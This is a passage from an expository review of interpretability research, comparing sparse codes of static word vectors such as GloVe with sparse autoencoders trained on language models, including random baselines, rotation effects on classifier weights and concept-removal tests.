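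In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran part of this last comparison on GloVe. They trained sparse autoencoders on its 300-coordinate vectors and on random normal vectors with the same mean and variance, then measured how accurately sparse codes could reproduce each set. The difference between GloVe and its random control was smaller than the difference between artificial data made from sparse features and the random control for that data. Both GloVe and its control became easier to code sparsely after passing through a small network with random weights. The study used only one random seed and did not measure readability. Still, a good sparse code appears to be weak evidence that training put meaningful features into the vectors.

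Şenel and colleagues come closest to the whole design. On a single training text, they compared the original GloVe vectors, a factor rotation of them, SPINE and SPOWV codes, and a non-negative model with 300 coordinates. They also included random vectors. They scored all of these with lists of categories, but gave judges questions about only two versions, the original GloVe and their own.

### From readable coordinates to explained predictions

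Subramanian and colleagues want readable coordinates so that people can tell from a classifier's weights why it made a prediction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives a text with vector $x$ the score $w^{\top}x$.

The difficulty is that the same classifier has a different list of weights on every set of axes. For a rotation $Q$,

$$w^{\top}x=(Qw)^{\top}(Qx)$$

so rotating the weights along with the vectors leaves every prediction unchanged. In the earlier example with coordinates for royalty and food, *queen* is (0.9, 0.1). A classifier with weights (2, 0) gives it a score of 1.8. On the axes turned by 45 degrees, *queen* is (0.71, −0.57) and the weights are (1.41, −1.41), which again gives 1.8. The first list suggests that only royalty matters, and the second that two hard-to-name quantities matter equally. Both lists describe the calculation exactly. The first is easier to understand,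 but the intrusion test cannot show whether it helps anyone predict what the classifier will do.

Sparse codes add a further problem, because a classifier trained on GloVe doesn't use SPINE's coordinates at all. SPINE's decoder does provide a way to translate between them. It reconstructs a word vector as $\tilde x=\sum_h z_h d_h+b$, where $z_h$ is the value of coordinate $h$, $d_h$ the direction that belongs to it and $b$ a fixed offset. The classifier's score for that word is then

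$$w^{\top}x=\sum_h z_h\,(w^{\top}d_h)+w^{\top}b+w^{\top}(x-\tilde x)$$

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one readable coordinate to the score. The last term is the part of the score that the code does not capture. If that term is large, the explanation leaves out much of what determines the classifier's score, however readable the coordinates are.

Averaging over a text also removes much of the sparsity. Subramanian and colleagues represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors. If 15 per cent of the coordinates are active for each word, independently of the other words, a 20-word sentence has non-zero values on about 96 per cent of all coordinates ($1-0.85^{20}$). The real share is probably lower, since SPINE vectors may be sparser and words in a sentence are often related. But a reader may still have to interpret several hundred small contributions.

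SPINE's classification tests measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the classifier's weights explain its decisions. A direct test would show people the SPINE coordinates with the largest contributions for a new text and ask them to predict the classifier's answer. Other groups would get similar lists for GloVe's original axes, for rotated axes, and for SPINE coordinates with shuffled labels. The texts should include some that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise people could score well by judging the text themselves. If SPINE's list helps people more than the other lists, readability has helped to explain the classifier. A second test would set one coordinate to zero and check whether predictions change mainly for texts about its theme.

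Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) ran the second kind of test on two language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They tried to remove a concept, such as a news category, without affecting related concepts, first using the models' original coordinates and then using sparse autoencoder features. When they set the coordinates or features most active for the concept to zero, the sparse features gave better results in 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would produce. When they instead reduced activations according to how strongly each value indicated the concept, the sparse features did better in 38 of 40.

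The sparse features had also scored better on a measure of how well single coordinates separate concepts. They gave no better control with the simplest intervention but much better control with a more careful one, a difference that a readability score alone would not have predicted.

### How far the lessons apply to language models

Some coordinates in a language model are less arbitrary than those in GloVe. Inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis. Comparing sparse features with these neurons is more informative than comparing them with GloVe's axes, because if the neurons are hard to read, an arbitrary rotation can't be the reason.

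Many comparisons, however, use a different baseline. The "neurons" of Fereidouni and colleagues are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. No activation function acts on those coordinates one by one, so they are more like GloVe's. Training may still treat them differently from other directions, since language models are usually trained with Adam. In matrix-sensing runs, Singh rotated the starting values and compared the matrices that training recovered. The rotation changed the result by about a third with Adam, but only by rounding error with gradient descent. Reordering the axes and flipping their signs had no effect with Adam, and the matrix recovered after rotation was no closer to the correct one. Adam thus depends on the axes, but that doesn't make them meaningful, and a random rotation would be a useful control for hidden states too.

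Differences in size and sparsity can also distort these comparisons. Fereidouni and colleagues give a coordinate the maximum separation score if all its activations belong to one concept. A sparse feature that fires on only one text meets this condition automatically, while a dense coordinate almost never does. On a set of news articles, the average score rose from 0.37 for the original coordinates to 0.65 for about 16,000 sparse features and 0.71 for about 65,000. Some of that rise may come from features that seldom fire.

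Some of the readable directions in static vectors seem to have counterparts in BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to fastText vectors and to 100,000 token vectors from BERT, and many of the resulting axes matched, including axes for first names, numbers, and ships and the sea. Axes chosen by variance matched less well.

Language models also allow a stronger control, a network with the same architecture but random weights. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict whether marked words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and both were far above those of a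 control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models than in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

This result makes sense because a random network still receives the same input whenever the same word appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to one word, and "the word *river*" is an easy description to write and check. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random ones it stayed low. The trained models had therefore learned something that the description score did not measure. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find what a model has learned.

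Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Their main comparison, with description scores of 0.87 and 0.90, is less damaging than it sounds, because the version that scored 0.87 could still learn a lot. Each feature's direction could move during training as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction that starts at right angles to some feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B, the model they used, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

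Stricter versions did worse on several measures. With completely fixed random directions, one type of autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance instead of 85. When the patterns that activate each feature were random instead, only about 30 per cent of features had a description score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. But fixed random directions did as well as trained ones at predicting a property such as a text's topic from the single best feature (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a property by chance. The same can happen when a researcher picks the best few of 3,000 sparse word coordinates.

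Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Sparse codes of word vectors may likewise capture common themes and miss rare ones, even when they reproduce the vectors fairly well.

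Static vectors aren't a useful baseline for telling apart the senses of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as *space* meaning outer space or a gap between teeth, to test whether the most active feature for that word in GPT-2 changed when its meaning did. Two newer types of autoencoder, designed to reproduce activations more accurately at the same sparsity, did worse than the basic type. GloVe and word2vec would fail any such test, whatever axes or sparse code one chose, because they give *space* the same vector in both sentences.
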